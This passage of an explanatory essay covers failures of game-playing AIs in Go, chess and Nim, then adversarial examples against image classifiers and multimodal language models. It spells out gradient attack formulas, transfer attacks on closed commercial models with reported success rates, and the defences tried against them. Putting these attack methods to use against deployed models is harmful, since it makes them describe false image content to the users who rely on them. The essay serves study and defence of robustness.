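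Hand-made inputs help only with the problem they describe. KataGo's network also receives inputs that mark stones with one, two or three liberties, and Wu once believed that liberty counts removed a network's blind spots about groups short of liberties. But KataGo has to recognise the danger to a large ring well before the ring is down to three liberties, and until then these inputs do not show how many it has left.

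### Closed positions and composed chess puzzles

Chess programs have long misjudged closed positions, in which locked pawns leave the other pieces few ways through. In a fortress, the weaker side draws despite a large difference in material by setting up a barrier the stronger side can't break. Penrose positions, named after the mathematician Roger Penrose, exploit this by giving one side extra pieces that seem overwhelming but can't reach any targets.

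*Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) notes that people can solve most of the puzzles that confuse chess programs, despite being much weaker players overall. It suggests that AlphaZero learns one near-optimal way of playing, which may work badly in positions unlike those it trained on. A person who gets stuck can drop the usual approach and try another.

To imitate this, they trained a single network to play as a team of players, with an extra input telling it which player to be. All but one of the players earned a small reward for placing their pieces differently from their most similar teammate. This reward fell to zero once the two were different enough, so that the players could concentrate on winning. For each position, the system chose one of the moves the players proposed.

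The team of players solved more problems than AlphaZero on five sets of difficult puzzles, including Penrose positions. Some of the results count a puzzle as solved if any player found the answer, which doesn't help in a real game because nobody knows which player is right. But the team also did better when it had to choose a move itself. In ordinary games, it was 50 rating points stronger than AlphaZero, enough to score about 57% against it.

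Zahavy and colleagues saw similar benefits from combining copies of AlphaZero that differed only in the random numbers used in training, so some of its blind spots in chess must arise by chance in a single training run. The misjudgement of rings in Go is different, because every independently trained program that Wu tested shared it.

Other chess failures come from the way AlphaZero-style programs search. Leela spends most of its search on moves its network already rates highly. According to *Chess AI* (2021), it examined 60 million positions in a composed puzzle without finding a forced checkmate, spending 92.5% of the search on a tempting capture and only 7.4% on the first move of the solution. *Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) describes a similar failure in a position from a real game between Leela and Stockfish 12. White could force checkmate in five moves, and Leela's network ranked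 the first of them second among its candidates, but Leela missed the checkmate even after more than a million visits. Conventional chess programs search the possible replies more systematically and, according to the paper, would typically find such a checkmate almost instantly.

According to its release notes, Stockfish 18 detects stalemates and evaluates fortresses "significantly better" than before, thanks to a refined search that adjusts evaluations according to patterns it finds along the way. The notes give no figures for this improvement and no results on Penrose positions. Version 18 is up to 46 rating points stronger than version 17, but that figure comes from whole games, so it is weak evidence of progress on closed positions.

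### A children's game that self-play does not master

In Nim, players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The mathematician Charles Bouton published a complete solution in 1901. The player to move writes the heap sizes in binary, one above the other, and counts the ones in each column. If every column has an even number of ones, that player is losing. Otherwise, the player can win by making every column even.

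Suppose the heaps contain 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters:

- 1 = 0001
- 3 = 0011
- 5 = 0101
- 7 = 0111
- 9 = 1001

The first column contains a single one and the last contains five, both odd numbers. Taking the whole heap of 9 leaves an even number of ones in every column, with none in the first, two in the second, two in the third and four in the last, so the opponent is losing.

Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim through self-play. With five heaps, its value output eventually identified the winning side in about 90% of positions. With six heaps, the figure was just over 60%, and with seven it stayed near 50%, no better than chance. The seven-heap policy was barely better than choosing moves at random. Yet the program's rating against its own earlier versions rose for much of its training, so someone looking only at the ratings would have thought it was learning the game.

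Even the five-heap program had severe blind spots. In the starting position above, it gave the winning move a probability of 97.9%. When the fourth heap held 5 counters instead of 7, it gave a losing move 97.4%. The only winning move was to take 7 counters from the heap of 9, which the program tried about nine times in a search of more than four million visits.

Zhou and Riis call a program a champion if it can get the best result from the normal starting position, often by steering the game toward familiar positions. They call it an expert if it can find the best move in any legal position. Self-play rewards a program for becoming a champion, and in some games a program can become one without becoming an expert.

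They argue that Nim is hard because the solution depends on parity, whether a number is odd or even. Covering part of a Go or chess board usually leaves some clue about who is ahead, but covering a single heap in Nim can remove all the information. Two control experiments support this explanation. In the first, they replaced the five-heap network with a table that had a separate entry for every position. The table chose moves about twice as accurately as the network. In the second, they gave each player their own heaps, so the best strategy was to take one counter at a time. The program learned this within ten rounds of training.

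The Nim result is weaker evidence about superhuman programs than the chess and Go results. The network was small, the program used only 50 to 100 visits per move, and Zhou and Riis don't claim that mastering the game is impossible for AlphaZero-style programs. Comparing the program with people is also difficult, because people who play Nim perfectly have usually been taught Bouton's rule. The experiment does show that a program's rating can rise through self-play without the program learning the principle behind the game.

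The problem becomes much easier if the network sees several successive positions, as Riis (2024) proposes in *Mastering NIM and Impartial Games with Weak Neural Networks*. According to Queen Mary University of London's *NIM* page, a network that sees only the current heaps stays near chance, while one that also sees the previous position can learn to respond to what has changed. If every column was even before the opponent moved, the network only has to make the columns that the move left odd even again.

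According to *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026), a standard AlphaZero program also became stronger at two other solved games, Connect Four and Chomp (a relative of Nim), but still did not play perfectly. Adding correct moves from a solver to its training brought it much closer to perfect play.

### Which failures went away

Ordinary training removed most of Leela's errors in four-piece chess endings. On the same positions, with the same amount of search, the early network made about 172,000 mistakes and the strong one made 714. This is the best evidence here that blind spots shrink as a program improves, although these endings came up regularly in both networks' own games.

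Other repairs needed a person to identify the problem first. Wu gave KataGo the answers to ladders, and Riis gave the Nim network a second position as input. Search fixed most of the remaining chess failures. Deeper search made Stockfish consistent, and Stockfish's more systematic search finds checkmates that Leela misses. Search probably fixes failures involving fortresses too, but the only evidence for that is Stockfish's own brief description.

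Neither a stronger network nor more search reliably removed KataGo's errors in the hardest Go endgames. Leela's rare contradictions also persisted at every search setting Fluri and colleagues tried, though the largest ones vanished. Both results come from networks that are now several years old. Nobody appears to have repeated the tests on KataGo's transformers or the latest version of Leela, so it is unclear whether these newer systems still have the same failures.

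## How can a tiny change to an image fool a vision model?

Someone attacking a vision model can edit its input directly, unlike someone attacking a Go program. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) discovered that tiny edits could fool image classifiers, which are neural networks that assign labels to pictures. For every image they tried, they found a change that a person could hardly see but that made the network choose a wrong label. They named the altered images adversarial examples and concluded that the networks had "intrinsic blind spots".

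One method started with a picture and a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change that would produce that label. In one demonstration, AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled a series of altered photographs as ostriches. The direction of a change mattered far more than its size. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, accuracy was still 51% after random noise made the digits hardly readable. Changes about a sixteenth as large, chosen to fool a particular network, reduced its accuracy to zero.

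The altered images also fooled other networks. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the MNIST data. They then altered images to fool one network, amplified the changes and showed the images to the other. The second network got 27% to 43% of them wrong, compared with less than 3% of images with random noise of the same size. So the blind spots can't all be accidents of one training run or one set of examples.

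### The attack as an optimisation problem

To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers *x*, one for the brightness of each pixel in each of three colours. The network has parameters θ, and *y* is the correct label. The loss L(θ, x, y) is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Training adjusts θ to make the loss small across many images. An attacker leaves θ alone and looks for a change δ to one image that makes the loss as large as possible:

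max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every *i*

Here δᵢ is the change to the *i*-th number and ε is the perturbation budget. A common budget is 8/255. Digital images usually store brightness in whole levels from 0 to 255, so this budget lets each value move by up to eight levels.

Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a large network, so attackers use the gradient, written ∇ₓL. It has one entry for each number in the image, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that number increases. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned it into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method:

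x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, +1 or −1, so every number in the image changes by the maximum allowed amount in the direction that raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues used this rule to make GoogLeNet, a newer image classifier than AlexNet, mislabel a photograph by changing its numbers by only the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

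A single step is accurate only if the gradient stays roughly the same along the way. The stronger attack takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this method, projected gradient descent, the standard test:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))]

Here xₜ is the image after *t* steps and α is the size of each step. The projection Π pulls any number that has moved more than ε from its original value back to the limit. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) used typical settings of ten steps of 2/255, with ε set to 8/255. Without the projection, those steps could move a number by up to 20/255. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label instead moves in the direction that lowers the loss for that label.

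Mądry and colleagues ran this attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses for each image were very similar, so they argued that other gradient-based attacks were unlikely to do much better. They acknowledged that rare changes with a much higher loss might still exist.

Both attacks require the network's weights, which the Go adversaries did not use. An attacker without the weights can train a separate network, alter images to fool it, and hope the same images also fool the original network.

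### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the main cause is simple arithmetic. Consider a linear classifier, which multiplies each number in the image by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Let a positive score mean "cat". To lower the score as much as possible, an attacker decreases every number with a positive weight by ε and increases every number with a negative weight by ε. If there are *n* numbers and the average size of a weight is *m*, the score falls by

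ε × m × n

An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 numbers. With a budget of 8/255 and an average weight of 0.01, the shift is

(8 ÷ 255) × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 47

In a classifier that converts scores to probabilities in the usual way, a score of 5 corresponds to more than 99% confidence. Changing each number by one brightness level would shift the score by about 5.9, enough to reverse the classifier's decision.

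Random changes mostly cancel out. If every weight has a size of 0.01 and each input value moves up or down by 8/255 at random, the score typically shifts by only about 0.12. An attacker who knows the weights can shift it nearly 400 times as far with changes of the same size. This advantage grows with the number of inputs, which makes large images especially vulnerable.

Goodfellow and colleagues found the effect in a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. It mislabelled 1.6% of ordinary digits and 99% of digits altered by the one-step attack, though people could still read the altered digits. Neural networks are not linear, but designers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. The same attack caused a deep network to mislabel 89.4% of digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

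The explanation also accounts for why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Networks trained on the same task tend to learn similar weights, so a change in a direction that fools one often fools another. Goodfellow and colleagues found that once a change went far enough in the right direction, the network stayed wrong over a wide range of change sizes. This contradicted an earlier suggestion by Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial examples occupy tiny pockets that random sampling almost never hits.

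However, the strict version of the theory, which assumes that a network behaves linearly between an image and its altered copy, is wrong. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found that the image and its copy lay in different linear regions, and that the network was less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. The success of multi-step attacks is also evidence against it, since one step would be enough against a truly linear network. But many small effects can still add up in a network that is only roughly linear.

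On this account, a network could have a sensible weight for every pixel and still be easy to fool, because ordinary training does not limit the combined effect of thousands of tiny changes. Goodfellow and colleagues judged the networks more harshly, comparing them to a "Potemkin village", an impressive façade with nothing behind it, because they work on natural images without having learned the underlying concepts.

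They also showed that confident error isn't inevitable. A different kind of network, which responds only to inputs close to examples it has learned, mislabelled 55.4% of the attacked digits, but its average confidence in those wrong labels was 1.2%. However, it generalised poorly to new images.

### Patterns that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that networks are vulnerable because they learn real patterns that people ignore. They define a feature as any number computed from an image, such as how furry it looks. Suppose there are two classes, with *y* equal to +1 for one and −1 for the other. A feature *f*, scaled so that its average is zero, is useful if

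E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0

where E is the average over all images. So a useful feature tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. It is robustly useful if this remains true after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature helps a model label images correctly, but a tiny change to the image can make it misleading. Ordinary training rewards any feature that improves accuracy, whether or not it is robust.

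To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on images whose labels all looked wrong:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.
2. For each training photograph, they chose a target class and made a tiny adversarial change that moved the classifier's answer towards it.
3. They relabelled the photograph with the target class. To a person, the result might be a picture of a dog labelled "cat".
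4. They trained a new network on these photographs alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

The researchers chose the target class either at random or by a fixed rule that assigned each class the same target every time. They repeated the experiment on a reduced version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

| Training images | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on normal ImageNet images |
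|---|---:|---:|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, target class set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most striking because, under the fixed rule, a network that learned from the visible content would label every dog a cat and get almost every image wrong. The new network must have learned something from the tiny changes that also helps it classify normal photographs.

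Other researchers soon questioned how much of this accuracy came from non-robust features. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) found that faint robust features in the altered images could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy when the targets were random. This objection is weaker for the fixed rule, where the robust features of the original picture point to the wrong answer. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network on unaltered images that were all mislabelled, and it still generalised to normal test images. Labels that are all wrong can therefore carry useful information, so good test accuracy doesn't by itself prove that the network learned from the tiny changes.

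Nakkiran built adversarial examples that appear to contain no useful features by searching for changes that fool one network but not ten similar ones. These attacks fooled their target 98.6% of the time, but made a newly trained network choose the same wrong label only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary attacks. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with them, accuracy on normal images was 2.5%, compared with 23.7% for ordinary attacks. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. As long as some do, eliminating the others won't solve the problem.

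Later work supports this compromise. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, checked whether an attack on one network also changed the answers of four others trained in the same way. When attacks could change the image only very slightly, many of the successful ones exploited quirks of the one network, but when larger changes were allowed, most manipulated features that the networks shared. Attacks that relied on quirks were also fragile. Ordinary adjustments such as flipping, cropping or slightly rotating the image restored the correct label for about 86% of the attacks designed to fool only one network, while about 95% of standard attacks still worked.

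A network that uses a shared non-robust feature has found a pattern that does predict the label, so the problem isn't a gap in knowledge in the usual sense. The network fails because it relies on that pattern even when the rest of the image contradicts it. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of these patterns are small parts of meaningful features, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, an attacker could add a faint trace of whiskers without making the animal look like a cat to a person.

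Researchers still disagree about how useful these patterns are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether a network can learn good general representations from them. According to *Natural Jammers* (2026), the earlier paper found that they help only when training uses labelled examples. *Natural Jammers* also reports that the patterns can mislead standard networks on unaltered photographs, and it identifies a set of normal test images on which networks trained to resist attacks do better than standard ones.

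### Ordinary errors that lie close by

The explanation most closely tied to ordinary performance starts from the fact that image classifiers are clearly worse than people at recognising pictures with random noise. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) asked how close the nearest misclassified image should be to the original, given how often a network fails on noisy copies of it.

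If the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, as it is for a linear classifier, the answer is exact:

d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here *d* is the straight-line distance from the clean image to the nearest error, σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each number, and μ is the share of noisy copies that the network gets wrong. Φ⁻¹ converts μ into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve, so an error rate of 1% becomes −2.33.

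A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers. If σ is 0.1, a typical noisy copy is 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.54 away from the original. But if the network gets just 1% of those copies wrong, the nearest image it gets wrong is only 0.1 × 2.33 ≈ 0.23 away, more than 20 times closer. Random noise spreads the change over thousands of directions, so very little of it moves the image towards the boundary, while an attacker can make the whole change in that direction.

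Neural networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues measured both quantities for several networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For most images, attacks found errors at about the distance the formula predicted. A theorem gives a related limit for noisy images. If a network gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong, at least half of the copies must be within 0.23 of an error, whatever the shape of the boundary. To push errors much further away, the network must make far fewer mistakes in noise.

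On this view, the flaw lies in what the model has learned. The model makes many ordinary mistakes, and adversarial examples are just the ones nearest to the original image, which an attacker is very good at finding. This fits the idea that uneven ability is lasting better than the linear explanation does, because models also fail on noisy images when there is no attacker.

Resistance to noise and resistance to attack are only partly linked, though. In experiments by Ford and colleagues, training on noisy images improved resistance to attack only moderately. Goodfellow and colleagues had trained MNIST networks on images with random changes of the same size as their attack, and the networks still mislabelled 86% to 90% of attacked digits. Ford and colleagues also found one MNIST network that had become more resistant to small attacks without getting better at handling noise.

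In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer a geometric explanation for why such small changes to an image can cause errors. They started with random noise and adjusted it until a network was more than 90% confident that it showed, for example, a cat. They repeated this many times and estimated how many independent directions the resulting images varied in. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the estimate was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. By the same measure, real photographs of one class vary in only about 10.

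Most of the generated images look like noise to people, so the network may have learned to tell cats from dogs without learning what rules out a cat. Since its "cat" region fills almost the whole space of possible images, a picture of anything else is likely to be near it. Across 18 networks, those that resisted attacks better had smaller regions, but even the most robust networks had regions that extended in about 250 directions. This correlation doesn't show that smaller regions cause the resistance, since training against attacks could produce both separately.

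Another possible cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so features share neurons and interfere with one another. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) presents evidence that this is at least one cause. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) finds that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but doesn't show that a network without it would be safe. If this explanation is right, the network may have learned the relevant features but store them so that an attacker can disturb one by changing others.

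### Training on attacked images

The most successful defence trains the network on attacks against itself, as in Go. Goodfellow and colleagues made this practical with their one-step attack. During training, half of the loss came from normal images and half from freshly attacked ones. The network's error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but its average confidence when wrong was still 81.4%.

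Mądry and colleagues expressed the goal as a contest between two optimisers:

min over θ of E[max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

The inner part is the attack described earlier. The outer part adjusts the network to reduce the damage the attack causes. In practice, training alternates between the two, altering each batch of images to fool the current network and then updating the network on the altered images. If the loss were close to zero for every allowed change to every image, no attack within the budget could succeed.

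With large budgets, networks trained on the one-step attack learned to recognise the narrow set of changes it produces but had no resistance to the multi-step attack. Mądry and colleagues therefore trained on the multi-step version. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, their network trained on a seven-step attack was 56.1% accurate against the one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps and 45.8% against twenty. A standard network that Salvatore and colleagues tested with the same budget was 0% accurate under attack.

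The adversarial training that produced this resistance also made the network less accurate on unaltered images. It labeled 87.3% of them correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same kind of network with ordinary training, so it made more than two and a half times as many mistakes. Adversarial training also takes more computation, because each of the seven steps requires its own gradient before the network can learn from the image. Small networks trained this way sometimes could not learn the task and gave every image the same label. In Go, by contrast, KataGo's main networks kept getting stronger while they trained on circular groups.

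Ilyas and colleagues offer a natural explanation for the loss of accuracy. If non-robust features help to classify normal images, a network that stops using them loses useful information. *Ignition Phase* (2025) describes the loss as common and cites theoretical work by Tsipras and colleagues on the trade-off between robustness and accuracy. But the trade-off isn't universal. Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarial training reduced the error rate on ordinary MNIST images from 0.94% to 0.84%. Ilyas and colleagues also describe an artificial problem with a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust solution, which robust training finds but ordinary training misses.

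Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from the data instead. They rebuilt each training image so that it contained mainly the features that an adversarially trained network uses, then trained a new network on those images in the ordinary way. The new network had some resistance to attack. But when Crawford and colleagues repeated this with a budget of 8/255, its accuracy under attack was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They found that the rebuilt images still contained non-robust features.

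Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network became much less resistant when the changes were slightly larger than the maximum used in training. Ford and colleagues found that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was about 55% accurate on images with severely altered contrast, compared with about 85% for an ordinary network.

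### Why so many defences failed

By 2019, researchers had published hundreds of papers on defences against adversarial examples. Ford and colleagues knew of only one paper, by Mądry and colleagues, whose robustness figures a third party had confirmed.

Many of the other defences made errors harder to find without removing them. Some reduced the number of brightness levels, compressed the image or randomly resized it before passing it to the network. When brightness is rounded to a few levels, for example, a very small change usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the standard attack has no direction to follow. But an attacker who knows about the rounding can calculate the gradient as if there were no rounding, then check that the altered image still fools the network with the rounding in place. An attacker can get around random resizing by averaging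 the gradient over many random sizes.

According to Ford and colleagues, Athalye and colleagues showed in 2018 that several published defences relied on vanishing gradients of this kind. The defences had looked strong because their designers tested them with attacks that the defences happened to disrupt. A failed attack gives only an upper limit on robustness, just as a Go program's win over one adversary is little evidence of how it would do against the best possible opponent.

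Some evaluations had even simpler faults. Mądry and colleagues point out that Shaham and colleagues reported 70% accuracy under attack with a budget of 0.7, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. With any budget above 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier could really be that accurate. Shaham and colleagues had tested their network only with the one-step attack.

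Ford and colleagues proposed testing defences by measuring accuracy on images with random noise, which takes little computation and does not depend on finding the best attack. A defence that moves errors further from the original image should usually improve accuracy on noisy images too. None of the failed defences they tested improved it.

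## Are the large vision models of 2025 and 2026 still fooled?

In tests from 2026, researchers could still get leading commercial models to describe a different scene more than half the time by slightly altering photographs. These systems are multimodal language models, which accept pictures as well as text and answer in words. A vision encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, and a language model writes its answer from those numbers and the user's question. If an attacker can make the encoder produce the wrong numbers, even a very capable language model will answer from false information about the picture.

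Errors are harder to identify in a multimodal model than in an image classifier, because a classifier picks one label from a fixed list, while a multimodal model can describe the same photograph correctly in many ways. Researchers therefore either ask questions with known answers or run a targeted attack, which succeeds only if the model describes a scene that the attacker chose in advance. A targeted attack is harder than one that succeeds with any mistake.

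### Attacks on open models

An open model's weights are public, so an attacker can calculate gradients through the whole model, as in the classifier experiments. Researchers call this a white-box attack. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes one on LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision, in which any wrong answer counted as a success. LLaVA answered 87.4% of questions about unaltered pictures correctly. Its accuracy fell steadily as the perturbation budget rose, but by only 36 percentage points at the maximum budget of 255/255.

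A change that large can erase the picture. If LLaVA still answered about half the questions correctly, either the attack was weak or the model could guess many answers from the wording of the questions. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, raises such guessing as a problem with these tests in general. The small drop is therefore poor evidence that LLaVA is robust.

*What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) reports lower accuracy for a newer open model, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, under an attack with a far smaller budget. With a budget of 16/255 and 300 steps, the attack reduced the model's accuracy to 28.7% on describing photographs and 37.9% on answering questions about them. The paper also reports that adapting the model with only 2,000 attacked images makes it highly resistant to this attack. Many defences for classifiers also looked strong until someone designed an attack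 to get around them, so this defence needs to be tested against an attack designed for it.

Other researchers are applying adversarial training, already used on classifiers, to multimodal models. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) trains LLaVA on images attacked with a budget of 4/255, and also tries replacing its vision encoder with adversarially trained ones.

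### Attacks on closed models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the weights of their leading models. An attacker can instead rely on transfer, altering an image to fool several open encoders, called surrogates, and then showing it to the closed model. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, start with a photograph *x* and a target picture *x′*. They look for a change δ that makes the surrogates treat the first like the second:

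min over δ of Σ Dₘ(fₘ(x + δ), fₘ(x′)), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every *i*

Here fₘ gives the numbers that surrogate *m* produces for a picture, Dₘ measures how far apart two sets of those numbers are, and the sum runs over all the surrogates. The distance has two parts. One compares summaries of the whole pictures. The other sorts each picture's local details into ten clusters and matches the clusters between the two pictures, with less pressure to match those that have no good counterpart. At every step, the method also tries brighter, darker and colour-shifted copies of the image, so that the change relies less on quirks of the surrogates.

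Jia and colleagues used five surrogates, 300 steps and a budget of 16/255, twice the usual budget for CIFAR-10 classifiers. They prepared 1,000 altered photographs, each with its own target picture, and asked each model to describe them in at most 25 words. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rated how similar each model's description of an altered photograph was to that model's description of the target. A similarity of at least 0.5 out of 1 counted as a successful attack.

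The attack succeeded in 75.0% of cases on average against six commercial models. In August 2026, the researchers added five newer models, and the attack averaged 66.7% against them. The lowest rate was 55.7%, against GPT-5.6 Luna, and the highest was 81.2%, against Gemini 3.7 Flash. Chance matches can't explain these figures, because the weakest attack they tested succeeded only 0.1% of the time under the same rule. The rates may understate how often the models were wrong, since a false description that doesn't resemble the target counts as a failed attack.

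Cleaning up the image before the model sees it helps only partly. In a smaller test with 100 pairs of pictures per model, the attack's average success rate against the first six models was 85.5% without any defence. JPEG compression reduced it to 80.3%, and a filter that replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood reduced it to 60.5%. The best of the six defences, a learned method for removing adversarial changes, reduced it to 58.7%.

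Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, concentrate the change on the parts of a picture that most affect a model's description. They find these parts by covering random patches and recording how the model's answers change. They report success rates of up to 97% across GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 when they could query the target model in this way. When they prepared the image by querying only an open model, the best rate against the target was 93%.

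Those are their best results, not averages, so they are not directly comparable with the 75.0% above. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy measure the change by its signal-to-noise ratio, which stayed above 30 decibels. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, that corresponds to a typical change of less than

255 ÷ 10^(30/20) ≈ 8 brightness levels

### Has transfer become harder?

Some later models are harder to fool with a fixed attack. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) cites a 2025 paper whose title reports a success rate above 90% against OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. When Jia and colleagues ran that attack, M-Attack, on later models, it succeeded in 28.5% of cases against GPT-5.5 and 53.5% against Claude Opus 4.8. The size of the drop is uncertain because the two papers may differ in their surrogate models and in what they count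 as a success.

In their own tests, Jia and colleagues ran three attacks on older and newer models under the same rules, which allows a better comparison. M-Attack-v2 and MPCAttack are the two strongest earlier attacks in their study.

| Model | M-Attack-v2 | MPCAttack | New attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 45.4% | 45.3% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.3% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
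| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.5% | 67.3% | 77.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 71.3% | 81.2% |

All three attacks did worse against OpenAI's newer model, slightly worse against Anthropic's, and slightly better against Google's. Results for an earlier attack also show no steady improvement in the models' resistance. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports success rates of 69.2% against Claude 4.6 and 76.5% against Claude 4.7. The companies disclose too little about their vision encoders for outsiders to tell whether OpenAI's gain came from a deliberate defence or from an encoder that happens to differ more from the surrogates.

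Better attacks have more than offset the gain. The new attack succeeded more often against GPT-5.6 Sol than either earlier attack did against GPT-5.5. Attacks may improve further. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) argues that earlier methods transferred poorly because they relied only on the surrogate's final layer, which fitted the altered images too closely to that one network.

Greater general ability did not protect the models much. All of the stronger attacks that Jia and colleagues tested fooled Claude Opus 4.8 more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model from the same company. Among open models, the new attack succeeded 82.1% of the time against the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL and 82.3% of the time against the 72-billion-parameter version. Most of the larger version's extra parameters are in its language model, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect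 of a larger vision encoder.

All three companies have released stronger models since August, and nobody appears to have published results from the same attacks on them.

### How robustness grows with scale

A closed model can look more robust than it is when attacks built on other models fail to transfer to it, because a slightly different change to the image may still fool it. White-box tests on classifiers avoid this problem by building the attack on the tested model itself. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used such tests to measure what larger networks and more data add to adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

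They trained networks of 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial pictures from image generators. They then fitted the results to a formula like the ones that developers use to plan language models:

L = A ÷ Nᵅ + B ÷ Dᵝ + E

L is a loss that combines errors on normal and attacked images, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The other symbols are constants estimated from the data. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E does not. The researchers also modelled the quality of the artificial images, because better ones lowered both E and the loss due to limited data.

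The formula helped them use computation more efficiently. Earlier record-holders had trained networks that were too large on too few images. With the same computation as the previous leading method, they trained a network less than a third as large that reached 71.59% accuracy under attack, about one point higher. With more computation, their best network reached 73.71% under attack, a record at the time, and 93.68% on unaltered images.

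Bartoldson and colleagues projected that accuracy under attack would rise slowly and level off near 90%, even with unlimited data. Three people on the team also labelled the 2,629 altered images that had fooled the best network, and got about 64% right on average. If they had labelled all the remaining images correctly, their overall accuracy would have been 90.46%.

That ceiling is rough, because three raters from one research team are a very small sample and the researchers had optimised the images to fool a network, not a person. On this estimate, reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors then in use. The researchers' best network had needed a little over 10²¹ calculations. Extending the curve across about nine powers of ten is risky, but the result shows how inefficient the method is.

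Progress since then has been modest. RobustBench publicly ranks defended classifiers by testing them with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed all 186 of RobustBench's adversarially trained models. The CIFAR-10 leader, by Amini and colleagues, was 75.28% accurate under attack, less than two points above Bartoldson and colleagues' record. None of the 98 models in the CIFAR-10 ranking dated from after 2024.

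Accuracy under attack is lower on harder datasets. On ImageNet, the 30 ranked models averaged 46.7%, with a budget of only 4/255. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, the 38 ranked models averaged 32.1% with the same budget as on CIFAR-10. These averages include old models, so the best current ones do better.

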